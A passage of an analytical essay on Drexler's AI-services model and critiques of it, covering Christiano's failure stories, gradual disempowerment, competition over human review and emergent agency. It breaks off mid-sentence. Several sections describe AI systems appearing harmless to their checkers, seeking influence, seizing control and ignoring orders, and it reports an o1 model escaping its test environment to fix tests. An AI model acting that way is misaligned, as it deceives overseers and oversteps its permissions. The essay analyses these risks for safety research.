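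His argument rests on the order in which capabilities arrive. The services that help people use powerful technology wisely may depend on many simpler services, which would already be widely used and hard to restrict by then. Shah agreed and said he didn't think anyone disputed this. The argument doesn't require an AGI agent, emergent agency or malice, though neither of them said how much harm people might suffer before the more complex services arrived.

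### A milder reading

Scott Alexander, a psychiatrist with a large readership, reviewed the report in Slate Star Codex's *Book Review* (August 2019). He wrote that Drexler did not completely dismiss Bostrom's disaster scenarios but wanted people to concentrate on the "relatively mild failure modes" of services. Alexander's example was a plane crash caused by a bug that testers had missed. He thought Drexler was more concerned about misuse by criminals, enemy militaries, or companies that create "an infinitely-addictive super-Facebook". Drexler seemed to hope that the usual institutions, or well-meaning people with superintelligent services of their own, could handle such misuse.

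Alexander, like Drexler, expected somebody to build a dangerous agent eventually. Monitoring services could detect it, others could plan how to get rid of it, and military research services could design weapons to fight it. In his reading, catastrophe could come only from such an agent, and help from superintelligent services made that less likely.

Alexander called the problems "mild", but the report doesn't say that, because Drexler never estimated how much harm misuse could do. The list of mild problems also includes an enemy military with superintelligent help, which seems out of place. Alexander also left out the speed of AI progress, which matters because faults that people could correct over thirty years may be much worse if they have only three. He wrote that human researchers would still have to apply the insights of AI research services, and that automating every part of the research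 would be an odd project that nobody would choose first. But automated research drives progress in Drexler's model, and Shah's summary describes the result as an intelligence explosion.

Alexander said he was unsure of his verdict. He remembered Drexler telling him a few years earlier that his work was getting a mixed reception. Several people who saw a draft of the review told him they still thought Bostrom was right. He also wondered whether agents might be easier to train than services, in which case developers could produce an agent without realizing it.

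### Getting what you measure

Alexander saw a link to the work of Paul Christiano, then a researcher at OpenAI, who worried that AI would be much more helpful to people who want more clicks or profit than to people who want something vaguer, such as a good society. In *What failure looks like*, Christiano (2019) developed this worry into a full account of how civilization could lose control of its future. He told two stories that both begin with a failure to solve intent alignment, the problem of getting AI systems to try to do what their operators want.

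The first story, which he called "going out with a whimper", runs as follows:

1. Trial and error works well for goals that people can measure over short periods, such as winning a voter for a candidate.
2. It doesn't work for helping the voter decide whether that candidate would bring about the society he wants, because no quick measurement shows success.
3. Machine learning greatly strengthens trial and error, so institutions become far better at improving their measured results than at achieving what the measurements stand for.
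4. People correct the measurements for a while. Eventually the system becomes too complex for them to understand, and they have to hand the correcting over to trial and error too.
5. Human reasoning can no longer compete, and people lose any real ability to steer society.

One of Christiano's examples is reported crime. Suppose a city has 1,000 crimes a month and residents report 60% of them, or 600. Preventing 100 crimes would lower the reported figure to 540. Discouraging complaints until residents report only half of crimes would lower it to 500. A system that tries both and keeps whichever lowers the figure most will discourage complaints.

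Every system in this story could be a service in Drexler's sense, with a narrow job and a deadline. The danger comes from using millions of them to pursue measurable goals. Drexler had noticed part of this when he warned about applications that please the people they harm, but he didn't say how the problem could become irreversible. Christiano gives two reasons why it could. First, a country that slows down falls behind economically and militarily. Second, the systems are optimizing partly for the appearance of prosperity, so people may never agree that something has gone wrong.

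The story is weakest in its middle stage, when people have only partly lost control. Carl Shulman, another researcher on AI risk, argued in the comments that this stage would not last. People with fairly well aligned AI would use it to undo the damage, and if they had lost the power to do that, they would soon lose nearly all control. Christiano accepted that the stage could be short in calendar time, perhaps about a year before AI systems took over by force. He had focused on it because he thought it was people's last chance to change the outcome.

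### Systems that seek influence

Christiano's second story does require AI systems with goals, but nobody has to build them on purpose, and they don't have to form a single utility maximizer.

1. Training tries out a huge number of policies, or ways of choosing actions, and keeps those that score well.
2. Once policies understand the world well enough, one that seeks influence will also score well, because doing the assigned job is a good way to gain influence.
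3. Developers who reward systems for seeming harmless make that the best strategy for an influence-seeker. If they automate the checking, the checkers may develop the same fault.
4. The influence-seeking systems make themselves useful, and society comes to depend on them.
5. A war, a cyberattack or a natural disaster sets off failures in many automated systems at once, at a time when people can no longer recover.
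6. The influence-seekers are still there afterwards, and people cannot get rid of them.

The second step is a version of the instrumental convergence thesis, since Christiano argued that many different goals could lead a system to seek influence. He didn't know how often training would produce such systems, but he thought it very plausible that it would do so by default. He acknowledged, though, that training changes policies a little at a time, so a system might settle into roughly the right behaviour before it was clever enough to benefit from seeking influence. Drexler's argument that optimization strips away unnecessary abilities is another reason for doubt, at least if seeking influence takes computation and doesn't improve the score.

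Christiano thought that spreading the work over many systems gives only limited protection, because the danger exists whether the reasoning happens in one computer or across "a whole economy of interacting agents". He granted that people would understand a system better if its developers didn't train all of it at once for a final result, which supports Drexler's preference for separate parts. But he expected a messy, distributed world to give influence-seekers more opportunities once they exist.

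Some readers missed how violent this ending was. Shulman complained that Christiano's wording led people to think no robot armies were involved, and cited a Vox article that described the first story as one of human irrelevance. Christiano agreed that he had communicated the end state badly and that "lots of obvious destruction" was an understatement. He also described a quieter version, in which military leaders give an order one day and find that their automated forces ignore it.

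On the podcast AXRP (2021), Paul Christiano explained why people could not reverse such a change. Once they had delegated the world's work to 100 billion AI workers, they would have no other way to get it done, and the workers could stop them from taking it back. His median expectation, though, was that people would solve intent alignment well enough to avoid catastrophe. In AI Impacts' *Conversation with Paul Christiano*, he guessed that failure to align AI makes the future about 10% worse in expectation, but called the number "kind of a random" one. A 10% expected loss could mean a one-in-ten chance of losing all the future's value or a one-in-five chance of losing half of it.

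Wei Dai thought even two stories were too few. His additions included AI-powered propaganda that makes everyone "effectively insane", and groups of people who settle different parts of the universe and build terrible societies with the help of obedient AI. Christiano classed both as problems separate from intent alignment. They are extreme cases of the human safety problems that Wei Dai had found missing from Drexler's report.

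### Harm when everything works as intended

In February 2019, two researchers connected with Drexler's institute argued that AI could be dangerous even without malice or misalignment. Zwetsloot and Dafoe (2019), in *Thinking About Risks From AI*, objected to sorting every risk into accidents and misuse, because both categories direct attention to the last step before the harm, the system that failed or the person who abused it. Technology can also change the situation in which people make decisions, so that competent and well-meaning people take dangerous risks. They called this view the structural perspective.

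Their historical example is the European railway system before the First World War. The trains worked as they should, but on one prominent and still debated interpretation, interlocking timetables forced governments to mobilize quickly and completely or not at all, which helped turn defensive decisions into a general war.

Their main example for AI is nuclear deterrence. If better data processing lets one country track another's missiles and submarines, the second country may escalate first in a crisis for fear of losing its ability to strike back, even if it wants only to defend itself.

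A simple calculation shows how the pressure builds. Suppose a government would suffer a loss *L* if its rival struck first, and a smaller loss *l* if it struck first itself. It thinks the rival will attack with probability *p*. Waiting then costs *p* × *L* on average, so striking first looks better when

*p* > *l* ÷ *L*

If submarines are impossible to find, retaliation makes *l* almost as large as *L*. The ratio *l*/*L* might be 0.95, so only near-certainty of an attack would justify going first. If a tracking service can find most of the submarines, the ratio might drop to 0.3. The rival can do the same calculation, which gives the government a reason to raise its estimate of *p*.

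Drexler's remarks on arms races had stopped short of this argument. Zwetsloot and Dafoe made it explicitly and added that the resulting war might not involve any AI systems. They wrote that it "remains to be seen how plausible this scenario really is", and they didn't discuss whether civilization would recover.

Structural pressures can also contribute to what looks like an accident. After an Uber self-driving car killed a person in early 2018, commentators blamed its vision system. Investigators found that the car had detected the victim early enough for its emergency brake to prevent the crash, but engineers had turned the brake off. They feared that an oversensitive brake would make the car look worse than its competitors, and they felt pressure to impress a new chief executive who was reportedly thinking of cutting their unit. Under Drexler's category of bad actors, the engineers would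 be to blame, but replacements under the same pressure may well make the same choice. Regulators and courts can change such incentives within a country, but rival states have no higher authority to do this for them.

### People who mean harm

*The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2018), published the year before Drexler's report, covered the danger that he listed under bad actors. It defines malicious use as all practices intended to compromise the security of individuals, groups or a society, and sorts the threats into digital, physical and political. For example, criminals might train machines to hack computers or deceive people at a superhuman level, and non-state groups might turn consumer drones into weapons.

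The argument starts with people who already want to do harm but lack the skill or labour, both of which AI can supply. The AI doesn't have to be good at the work. *Global AI experts sound the alarm*, the University of Cambridge's announcement of the 2018 report, says that abilities below the human level may be "much more scalable than human labour". Suppose a swindler writes 50 messages a day and fools one reader in 25, for a total of two victims. A program that fools only one reader in 5,000 but sends a million messages finds 200.

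Whether cheaper attacks lead to catastrophe depends on how well defenders can use the same technology. *The malicious use of artificial intelligence* discusses the long-term balance between attackers and defenders but, according to its abstract, does not conclusively resolve it. Its definition of malicious use sets no minimum scale, so it covers a stolen password as well as an attack on a whole society.

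### How far each account goes

An account of catastrophe has to explain what starts the harm, why other people fail to stop it and, if the catastrophe is existential, why nobody can reverse it. Drexler explains all of this for only one danger, an AGI agent that somebody builds with the help of AI services. Even there, he takes the later steps from the older argument about goal-seeking agents and adds an explanation of why such an agent would become easier to build.

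Drexler comes close to making a case for catastrophe in one other scenario, in which a group pulls far ahead by automating its research in private. The group would not need an AI that had its own goals, but Drexler never says what a malicious group would do with its lead. Shah thought that people might try to take over the world using only AI services, and that "maybe that could succeed".

Drexler describes the money-maximizing system's path in detail, but that path ends with a power cut. For his other dangers, he gives only headings and examples. The accounts by Christiano and by Zwetsloot and Dafoe include many of the missing steps.

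| Danger | Who or what causes the harm | Must an AI have goals? | Sudden or gradual | Permanent end state | Path to catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drexler: AGI agent built with services | Its builder, then the agent | Yes, open-ended ones | Possibly sudden | Yes, in the worst case | Full, but partly borrowed |
| Drexler: one group's private lead | The group | No | Possibly sudden | Possibly | Partial |
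| Drexler: bad actors | People, including reckless developers | No, though the money-maximizer has one | Not stated | Not stated | Heading; the money example stops short of catastrophe |
| Drexler: disruptive applications | Users with legitimate interests | No | Not stated | Not stated | Heading |
| Drexler: seductive applications | Systems that please people | No | Not stated | Not stated | Heading |
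| Drexler: emergent agent-like behaviour | Services in combination | Only the combined system | Not stated | Not stated | Heading |
| Christiano: getting what you measure | Institutions that optimize measurable results | Only short-term, measurable ones | Gradual | Yes, though Shulman doubted that the halfway state would last | Full |
| Christiano: influence-seeking systems | AI systems that training produces by accident | Yes | Gradual build-up, usually a sudden end | Yes | Full |
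| Zwetsloot and Dafoe: unstable deterrence | Competition between states | No | Gradual build-up, sudden war | Not stated | Full as far as nuclear war |
| *The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence* | People who intend harm | No | Either | Not stated | Depends on an unresolved balance between attack and defence |

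## From 2019: would competition lead people to build open-ended agents and hand over decisions?

Drexler's model is reassuring only as long as people choose to use bounded services when they could build open-ended agents, and choose to keep the most important decisions for themselves. Competition could undermine either choice without the other. An army could hand its targeting to a system that only picks targets, and even a person with no rivals could build an agent whose only goal is to make money.

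### Who would want an AGI agent?

Drexler considers two reasons why people thought AGI agents were unavoidable. AI that improves itself might turn into such an agent, or the agents might be so valuable that somebody would build them. He answers the first by pointing to research automation. To the second, he replies that customers want results, such as a driven car or a proved theorem, and care about quality, reliability and cost. No single result requires every ability, so a firm that wants a bridge gains nothing from a designer that can also write symphonies. Customers as a whole do need a way to get new abilities, but a service that develops new services gives them one.

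This claim is narrower than the slogan that AGI agents "offer no compelling value". Drexler thinks nobody needs a system that modifies itself and pursues open-ended goals of its own. His pool of services does include bounded agents and a service that coordinates all the others behind a single interface. A user might not be able to tell that service from a well-behaved AGI agent.

Gwern's essay on tool AI, which dates from 2016, contains an earlier case for the other side. People don't want good directions, he argues, but to be at their destination without driving. An AI that only advises leaves a person to carry out the advice, and the person is slow. Gwern makes the point with Amdahl's law, a rule from computer engineering about how much a process gains when one part of it gets faster. If a person takes up a fraction *h* of the time that a decision needs, and the machine's part becomes *s*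 times faster, the whole process speeds up by a factor of

1 ÷ (*h* + (1 − *h*)/*s*)

In Gwern's example, a person accounts for half the delay in a high-frequency trading system, so even an infinitely fast machine could only double the system's speed. As the machine improves, the person's share of the delay grows, and so does the benefit of removing the person. If the machine's half becomes ten times faster, the process takes 55% as long as before, and the person accounts for 91% of that time. Gwern thinks a firm might even accept a replacement with worse judgment if it were fast or cheap enough. He grants that regulation and fear of rare disasters could slow the change, but expects the pressure to remain.

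He also argues that agents will be more intelligent than tools, because choosing actions helps a system learn. The Go program AlphaGo first learned to predict the moves in records of human games, which took it to the level of a professional. It became superhuman by playing against itself, which let it try positions that no human game contained. Gwern adds a short proof that an agent can always match a tool, because the agent can choose to only give advice.

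These arguments work well against Karnofsky's tool AI, which never acts. They are weaker against Drexler's model, in which services can act, as a self-driving car does. AlphaGo practiced only within a board game, and when the practice ended, the program still only played Go. The proof shows that an agent has more options than a tool, but not that its owner can trust it to choose among them.

Amdahl's law does limit bounded services, though, because someone has to define each task, where it ends and what the system may use. As services get faster, that person becomes the bottleneck. A system with a broader goal needs fewer instructions, so it waits on them less.

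### Can separate services keep up?

Richard Ngo's post on Thinking Complete questioned whether a collection of services could perform as well as one unified system. He thought a powerful service would be hard to make safe on its own, while weak services would be hard to combine well enough to compete.

Ngo used writing the post as an example. He had to keep in mind an overall impression of Drexler's ideas, which he had formed from conversations and essays and which changed as he wrote. He could not see how a service for understanding ideas and a service for writing essays would divide that work. He did not object to modules in general, but people have to be able to specify what each service does, and developers were already getting better results by training whole systems than by designing the parts themselves. Many tasks also use the same abilities, so one system that reuses them should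 be more efficient than many systems that each learn them separately.

General-purpose language models have since confirmed much of this. Drexler conceded in 2023 that they significantly weakened his argument that general agents would be too complex, though he did not think they refuted it. But a system with many skills can do one bounded job at a time. Ngo's example shows that the skills may belong in one system, but not whether that system would have a lasting goal.

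Ngo's argument about coordination comes closer to showing that. Somebody or something has to combine services for new tasks, and an AI that does this well would need a broad understanding of the world. It would also have to see complicated plans through however long they took, so it would be hard to set a time limit on its job. Ngo guessed that Drexler would divide the coordinator into bounded services too. The dispute would then return to whether the divided version could compete.

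Ngo accepted that services would probably replace people in most difficult mental work well before anyone built a single superhuman AGI. He also thought a superintelligent collection of services was significantly less likely than a unified agent to cause an existential catastrophe. But he expected unified agents to overtake the services eventually, and he did not trust global coordination to stop people from building them.

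Peter McCluskey looked for a realistic case in which delays from human checks would give people a strong reason to use an AGI agent. The best example he could think of was cancer research. He estimated that dividing the research into tasks that people could check might delay a cure by hours or perhaps months, and thought most people would accept that.

A reader suggested stock trading as an example and mentioned the Flash Crash of 2010, in which US share prices plunged and then quickly recovered. Regulators said high-frequency trading without human supervision had contributed to the crash, though others credited such trading with the recovery. The reader was more worried about military AI. Military goals are harder to specify than the value of a portfolio, but rough measures of them probably exist, and nobody wants to fall behind.

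Trading shows that firms will stop approving individual actions when acting faster is more profitable, but it is weaker evidence that they will give a machine open-ended control. One person who worked in the industry described its programs as among the most autonomous in use, but said that firms tightly restricted what the programs could do.

McCluskey was about 50% confident that services, together with normal vigilance by developers, would be enough to avoid a global catastrophe from AI. He also proposed a warning sign. If developers found they had to give their systems broad goals to compete, everyone would know the risk was high and that something was wrong with Drexler's model.

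### An agent that makes its owner rich

In 2023 Drexler wrote that he still knew of no persuasive argument for the superior value of powerful, unitary agents. Roman Leventov, another writer on AI safety, argued that services may do everything the productive economy needs, but that a person who just wants more money would find enormous value in an agent that earns it by any available means, with little or no supervision.

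The argument depends on the difference between what is valuable to society and what is valuable to an owner, as does Drexler's own example of a money-maximizing system. Suppose a trader learns of a drought an hour before everyone else and makes $1 million by buying wheat. The other traders lose about that much, and nobody has grown any more wheat. Society has little reason to want a machine that searches for such opportunities all day, but the trader could make a lot of money with one.

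Bounded services could also find investments and carry out trades, with the owner approving each one. The agent would save the owner's time and catch opportunities that appear while the owner is asleep. That advantage may be modest for an investor who buys and holds, but very large in a market where prices move in milliseconds. Drexler's claim about compelling value therefore makes more sense as a statement about what society needs than as a forecast of what individuals will buy.

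### From reading to acting

By early 2026, developers were equipping AI systems to act on a large scale. *How are AI agents used?* (Stein, 2026) examined 177,436 tools that developers published for AI agents between November 2024 and February 2026. A tool is a function that an agent can call, for instance to search a database, edit a file or send a payment. The tools came from public servers that use the Model Context Protocol, the leading standard for connecting language models to other software. Stein, of the UK AI Security Institute and the University of Oxford, used a language model to sort the tools into those for perception, reasoning and action.

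| Measure | Start of the period, unless dated | February 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Action tools, share of downloads | 27% | 65% |
| Action tools, share of downloads from registered companies | 21% | 71% |
| General-purpose tools, share of downloads | 41% | 50% |
| Servers that can make payments | 47 (January 2025) | 1,578 |
| New servers with signs of AI help in their creation | 6% (January 2025) | 62% |

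Gwern's prediction that people would want AI to act has held up well on these figures. They provide much less evidence about open-ended goals. An agent's reach depends on its tools, but Stein treats its autonomy and the complexity of its goals as separate properties and doesn't measure them. Software development and other IT work accounted for about 90% of server downloads, and an agent that edits a program until it passes its tests is still delivering a service. Downloads are also an imperfect measure of use, because they don't show whether an agent ever called the tool, and the study could not cover firms' private tools.

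The growth of general-purpose tools removes one of the limits that made services reassuring. A program whose only tool looks up train times can do nothing else, whatever its goal. An agent that controls a web browser can do most of what a person can do online, so its owner has to limit the task with instructions, permissions and monitoring. In Stein's data, servers that could act made up 94% of the downloads of general-purpose servers. The payment servers, many of them for cryptocurrency, would also give anyone building Leventov's money-earning agent some of the software they needed.

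AI companies are trying to build agents because users want them and "it makes business sense", according to *Aren't AIs just tools?*, an online supplement to the 2025 book in which Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares argued that superintelligent AI would kill everyone. The supplement adds that AI systems tend to become more driven as companies train them to be more effective. Its evidence includes a case in which OpenAI's o1 model broke out of its test environment to fix some broken tests.

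That incident is worrying because the model overstepped a boundary while working on a job somebody had given it. This differs from the concern in the older argument about AGI agents, because a system can overstep a boundary without any goal that outlasts the job. The incident therefore bears on the safety of services too. It doesn't show that developers have had to adopt the broad goals McCluskey proposed as a warning sign.

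### Keeping the strategic decisions

People can lose control of decisions even if no one builds an open-ended agent. Drexler expects competition to push people to hand tactical decisions to machines but not strategic ones, mainly because of speed. Fast decisions are an advantage in missile defence and high-frequency trading, whereas strategic plans guide action over months or years, so people have time to think about them. Strategic decisions also have higher stakes, and people may not agree on what counts as success.

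Drexler argues that leaders can use AI for such plans without giving up control, because a system that could make excellent decisions could also suggest excellent options. Choosing between those options need not cause delay. For example, the United States has revised its nuclear strategy over decades, but the strategy allows for an overwhelming counterstrike within a very short time. In an emergency, a leader could choose quickly from a set of good options. Handing over decisions at higher and higher levels would bring more risk and less benefit, so he expects leaders to keep their authority.

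A hypothetical example shows what he has to establish. Two rival powers, A and B, each choose whether to have people review the strategic plans that AI systems make for them. The first number in each pair is A's payoff and the second is B's, and higher numbers are better.

| | B keeps human review | B drops it |
|---|---|---|
| A keeps human review | 3, 3 | 1, 4 |
| A drops it | 4, 1 | 2, 2 |

If B keeps review, A gets 3 by keeping it too and 4 by dropping it. If B drops review, A gets 1 by keeping it and 2 by dropping it. A therefore does better by dropping review whatever B does, and the same is true for B. Both drop it and get 2 each, although they would have got 3 each if both had kept it. This is a prisoner's dilemma, and it can arise even if neither side trusts its machines or wants to lose control.

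Drexler in effect denies that strategic decisions have these payoffs. If choosing from a menu takes almost no time, a power that drops review gains little and risks a machine doing something its leaders would have rejected. Suppose a power gets 3 if it keeps review and 2 if it drops it, whatever its rival does. Each side then does better by keeping review, so they need no agreement.

In an intermediate case, the power that drops review alone gets 2.5, and the other numbers in the table stay the same. Each side then prefers to keep review if its rival does, because 3 is more than 2.5, but prefers to drop it if its rival has, because 2 is more than 1. Review can last for years and then collapse because of a rumour that one side has dropped it.

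Drexler's reply therefore holds if review is only a small burden, if whoever drops it bears most of the risk, and if keeping it doesn't make anyone vulnerable to a faster rival. Each condition is open to doubt.

### How much does human review cost?

The nuclear example works for events that planners foresaw. Drexler thinks surprises requiring a large strategic response at superhuman speed would be rare, especially for leaders who already had superhuman advice. But the rival would have superhuman advice too, and could use it to create surprises. A response planned in advance also depends heavily on whatever system decides that the triggering event has happened. In an emergency, a leader who picks from a menu by instinct keeps the authority to decide but contributes very little to the decision.

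Gwern's history of "advanced chess", in which people play with the help of computers, offers some evidence about choosing from menus. At first, grandmasters chose most of the moves and used the machine to catch blunders. Later, players mostly selected from moves that several programs suggested, and this still helped them win. From around 2007, players increasingly won by exploiting their human opponents' mistakes, some as trivial as clicking on the wrong square. The people who remained useful mainly prepared openings.

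A simple calculation shows why a helpful reviewer can become a liability. Let *e* be the share of cases in which the machine's first choice is wrong, *c* the share of those errors that the reviewer corrects, and *m* the share of good choices that the reviewer spoils. Review improves the results only if

*e* × *c* > (1 − *e*) × *m*

Suppose the reviewer corrects half of the machine's errors and spoils 5% of its good choices. If the machine is wrong 20% of the time, the reviewer corrects 10% of all cases and spoils 4%. If the machine is wrong only 1% of the time, an equally skilled reviewer corrects 0.5% and spoils almost 5%.

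But unlike chess, strategy often has no agreed goal. When leaders choose between a victory with heavy losses and an uncertain peace, part of their job is to decide what their country wants, and a machine's record of winning doesn't settle that. This supports Drexler's distinction. But organizations tend to judge themselves by things they can count, such as profit or territory. By such a measure, review may look like a pure drawback, even if its purpose is to stop the rare plan that would score well but horrify people.

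Review also requires people, who may be scarce. Gwern writes that the US Air Force had great difficulty hiring and keeping enough pilots to oversee its drones, and he saw signs that the pressure of operations was leading them to approve decisions without really checking them. He adds that by 2019 Pentagon papers had begun to discuss autonomous weapons that people could audit only afterwards. Drexler would call most drone strikes tactical and expect machines to take them over. But the same shortage could affect any staff that has to check a growing number of plans, and no one could detect it from an official rule requiring human approval.

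### Who can remove the person in charge?

Ngo applied the argument to companies. Once a chief executive cannot improve on an AI's strategic advice, or on how another AI carries it out, the company has no reason to keep the executive. It could merge the narrow systems into one that makes decisions and acts on them, and it might well give that system an unbounded goal such as "maximise shareholder value". According to Ngo, Drexler agreed that this was dangerous and considered it more relevant than other threats.

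That is a striking concession from Drexler, who called the arguments for ceding strategic control "surprisingly weak". The two views are compatible because his forecast has an exception. He expects senior decision makers to keep their authority "unless forcibly dislodged", perhaps by more powerful people who have stopped trusting them. A chief executive answers to shareholders, and if they believe that a rival company is growing faster without a human executive, her wish to stay in charge won't protect her for long. The forecast is more convincing for a head of state whom nobody can easily dismiss, though a state can still lose to a rival state.

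Rules could change the incentives. In the first payoff table, any penalty greater than 1 for dropping review would make keeping review the better choice in every case. A government could impose such a penalty on companies, but not on rival states.

Rivals who face each other repeatedly may be able to keep up review without outside enforcement. Each can review its plans for as long as the other does and stop for good once the other cheats. Cheating then gains 1 point in the first round, when the cheat gets 4 instead of 3, and loses 1 point in every round after that. The cheat gains nothing overall if each round counts for at least half as much as the one before. This only works if the rivals expect further rounds and each can tell whether the other still reviews its plans, which is much harder than counting missiles.

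### If one developer pulls ahead

A large enough lead could end the competition. Drexler thought research automation was compatible with having many independent groups, though he warned that private tools could let one of them pull far ahead.

Fast progress alone would not increase the leader's relative advantage. If two developers' tools both double in power every six months, and one developer is six months ahead, its tools will always be twice as powerful as the other's. The ratio grows if the leader's private tools also let it improve faster than its rival. Suppose the leader's tools double in power every five months and the rival's every six. After 30 months, the leader's tools have doubled six times and the rival's five, so the ratio has doubled. After 60 months, it has quadrupled.

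A gap like this both encourages and discourages human review. A secure leader has time to wait for review, whereas developers a few weeks apart may feel that they don't. But a developer that expects to fall behind for good has a reason to gamble before that happens, and a group about to gain a permanent lead has less reason to worry about how others will respond.

According to one viewer of a talk on his model, Drexler argued that powerful actors would not try to take over the world because others would probably stop them. A takeover would require overthrowing the government of China, among other things. The viewer replied that such deterrence depends on rough equality. If the United States secretly made a major advance in computer hardware, for example, it could run AI systems that its rivals could not, even if the software leaked.

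Drexler did not think centralization would necessarily change how the research works, since one leader could also use many separate services. He thought concentrating capabilities could make them easier to control, while dividing complementary capabilities between organizations could make each organization depend on the others and see more of what they were doing. He didn't say which arrangement he preferred.

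### Losing influence a little at a time

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) developed the worry about competition into a full argument that it could lead to existential catastrophe. The argument doesn't assume a sudden jump in capabilities or a coordinated attempt by AI systems to seize power. It also doesn't require anyone to build a utility maximizer, because the AI systems doing the work could be bounded services.

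They start by asking why economies and states serve human interests as well as they do. One reason is that people steer them deliberately, by voting or choosing what to buy. A less obvious reason is that these systems depend on people. Workers have received about 60% of US national output for more than a century, and consumer spending accounts for about 70% of it. Companies therefore have to sell things people want, and people can buy them mainly because companies need their work.

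If AI can do nearly all mental work better and more cheaply, this dependence weakens. A company that insists on strict human oversight falls behind one that gives AI systems more control. Investors prefer businesses that can copy their workers by using more computing power. People also have less reason to spend years training for jobs that machines may soon do, so human skills decline even before those jobs are automated.

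Kulveit and colleagues distinguish relative from absolute disempowerment. Suppose an economy produces 100 units and workers receive 60. If output grows tenfold while labour's share falls to 10%, workers receive 100 units. They are better off, but they direct a much smaller part of the economy. If output only triples, a 10% share gives them 30 units, half their original income. Income from property or public benefits could make up the difference, so the outcome depends on who owns the machines and what governments do.

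Governments would face similar pressures. A state that relies on its citizens for taxes and soldiers has to look after them to some extent. When it relies on them less, it can neglect them, as some states funded by oil revenue already do. Police and soldiers can refuse an order or stand aside during an uprising, but automated forces may do neither. A country that kept people in charge of defence and economic planning could also fall behind countries that gave AI more control.

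Kulveit and colleagues argue that governments may fail to restrain companies, and voters may fail to restrain governments, because influence between institutions can work in either direction. The tobacco industry spent decades using its wealth to shape government policy and public attitudes. Companies that profit from replacing people could do the same, and their influence would grow with their profits. In the worst case, people would lose the means to meet even their basic needs and the power to reverse the change.

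This account also offers an answer to Drexler's forecast that leaders will keep their authority. They may keep formal authority but ask AI systems which laws to pass, how to write them and what the existing law says. In a later exchange, Kulveit compared such leaders to the British monarch. Officials still collect taxes in the king's name, but he has little say in how they do it or what happens to the money. A reader objected that British kings had not lost their power through gradual, peaceful change. Charles I lost a civil war and was executed, and James II was deposed. That history looks more like a violent takeover, which the theory of gradual disempowerment was not supposed to require.

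### Would people let it happen?

Tom Davidson, another researcher on AI risk, replied in *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* that he considered these risks about ten times less likely than an extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe from misaligned AI. He suggested that people might be able to respond to the problems as they emerged. He also disputed that handing decisions to AI is necessarily bad. He argued that people are often selfish, closed-minded and incompetent, and that aligned AI could be better in all these respects, so refusing to hand over control to it might be a grave mistake.

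In the discussion that followed, Davidson argued that people with aligned AI would have good advice about where events were leading and systems to invest their money. If AI workers were easy to copy, competition might drive their wages down to the cost of running them, so they could not save. He found it puzzling that presidents and company heads would see that they were losing power and still fail to coordinate. In his view, the convincing versions of the story depend on either misaligned AI or a small group taking power from everyone else.

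Kulveit answered by asking whose wishes a government's AI would follow. If it served the state as an institution, officials could end up approving decisions that none of them had really made. If it served the president personally, it would turn a republic into a dictatorship. Davidson already feared this kind of concentration of power, so in the second case he and Kulveit disagree mostly about what to call it.

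*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) instead criticizes accounts of this kind for relying heavily on a shared assumption, that AI will keep progressing without interruption while people gradually lose influence. AI development needs electricity, chip factories and public order, and mass unemployment could cause a revolt or an economic crisis that halts it. A halt would give people another chance to take back control, though they might have to do so during the crisis.

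One of Kulveit's co-authors thought the main problem would be that, even if researchers learned how to align AI, the aligned systems might perform so much worse that competitors would refuse to use them. This is the same situation as in the first payoff table, with alignment in place of human review. Davidson had already accepted that competition could push people into handing power to misaligned AI. If aligned systems were 1% less productive, ordinary laws and customers' preferences could probably make up the difference, but if they were half as productive, a company or country that insisted on them would need its rivals to do the same.

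## From 2019: when combined services behave like an agent

If companies hand work to AI systems because their rivals do, they can push people out of the economy, even if no company or AI system is aiming for that result. Drexler used the word "tropism" for this kind of drift, in which a whole system moves toward an end that no part of it plans. He also worried about emergent agency, in which services that work together start to pursue goals that nobody designed into them. People can often stop a tropism by changing the incentives behind it, but an emergent agent might notice the attempt and work against it.

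### What the report denied and what it left open

Drexler wrote that informal discussions of AI safety widely assumed that a system of rational agents amounts to one larger agent. He called the case for this "extraordinarily weak". He argued that game theory does not guarantee that rational agents will jointly maximize anything. He also pointed out that a client who distrusts one adviser's plan can take it to a competing adviser, and that describing the two advisers as a single agent ignores this option.

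In the same part of the report, Drexler conceded that the unintended emergence of agents from AI services "must be a real concern", because evolution produced powerful agents, including humans, from ancestors with much simpler minds. In another section he added that stable, well-tested components can implement fully general mechanisms, so some ways of connecting them could lead to problems "of unexpected kinds". He saw no clear boundary between maximizing a utility function and merely reacting in ways that blind evolution has shaped. He therefore wanted research on designing systems that stay reliable and transparent, and research that used models of agents to work out what a dangerous combination would look like.

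He was fairly calm about the danger because he expected developers to notice and avoid architectures that behaved strangely, perhaps with help from AI. He thought this was inherently easier than confining a self-modifying AGI agent that might treat them as adversaries. That is plausible for a system with a developer, but a market in which thousands of firms connect their services to one another has no developer, and a troublesome combination might exist for only a few hours. In *X-AgentRed*, Jung, Wang and colleagues (2026) found in simulations that harm can arise across linked services even when a single AI agent is carrying out a harmless request.

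### Why a tropism is not a will

Drexler accepted that all five of Bostrom's convergent subgoals would appear in a pool of services. He thought local incentives would produce them, without an agent planning toward a larger goal.

| Subgoal | How it arises in a pool of services |
|---|---|
| Survival | People keep software that is useful and doesn't disrupt its own operation, and scrap the rest |
| Keeping goals unchanged | Security services protect other software from tampering |
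| Becoming more intelligent | Many bounded research tasks add up to more capable AI |
| Better technology | Competition drives a host of loosely connected development projects |
| More resources | Services earn them by being useful, or take them by theft or fraud |

The second row shows how much a tropism can differ from the same subgoal in an agent. Bostrom's agent guards its goals against everyone, including its makers, whereas security software guards a program against intruders but lets the owner upgrade or replace it.

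Drexler noted that participants in the global economy already pursue all five subgoals. He allowed that it may be useful to talk as if an economy or an ecosystem had a will, but denied that a tropism is equivalent to a will. He warned against a "motte and bailey" argument, in which someone defends the modest claim that an economy full of AI tends to accumulate resources, then relies on the bolder claim that it plans to. He also rejected the idea that a diffuse system would turn itself into an agent to pursue these subgoals better. That argument is circular, because a system must already be an agent to do something in order to reach a goal.

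Drexler's reasoning removes one reason for fear, that people would face an opponent that foresees their actions and prepares for them. It gives much less reason to expect the damage to be small. Fishing fleets can empty a sea without anyone planning it, even when every captain would prefer to keep it full. Drexler did not estimate how much harm a tropism could do.

### Drift without a planner

Simple arithmetic can produce a tropism. Imagine two variants of a service that start with equal budgets. The first earns a return of 10% each round, the second earns 12%, and both reinvest everything. After *n* rounds, the second variant's share of the combined budget is

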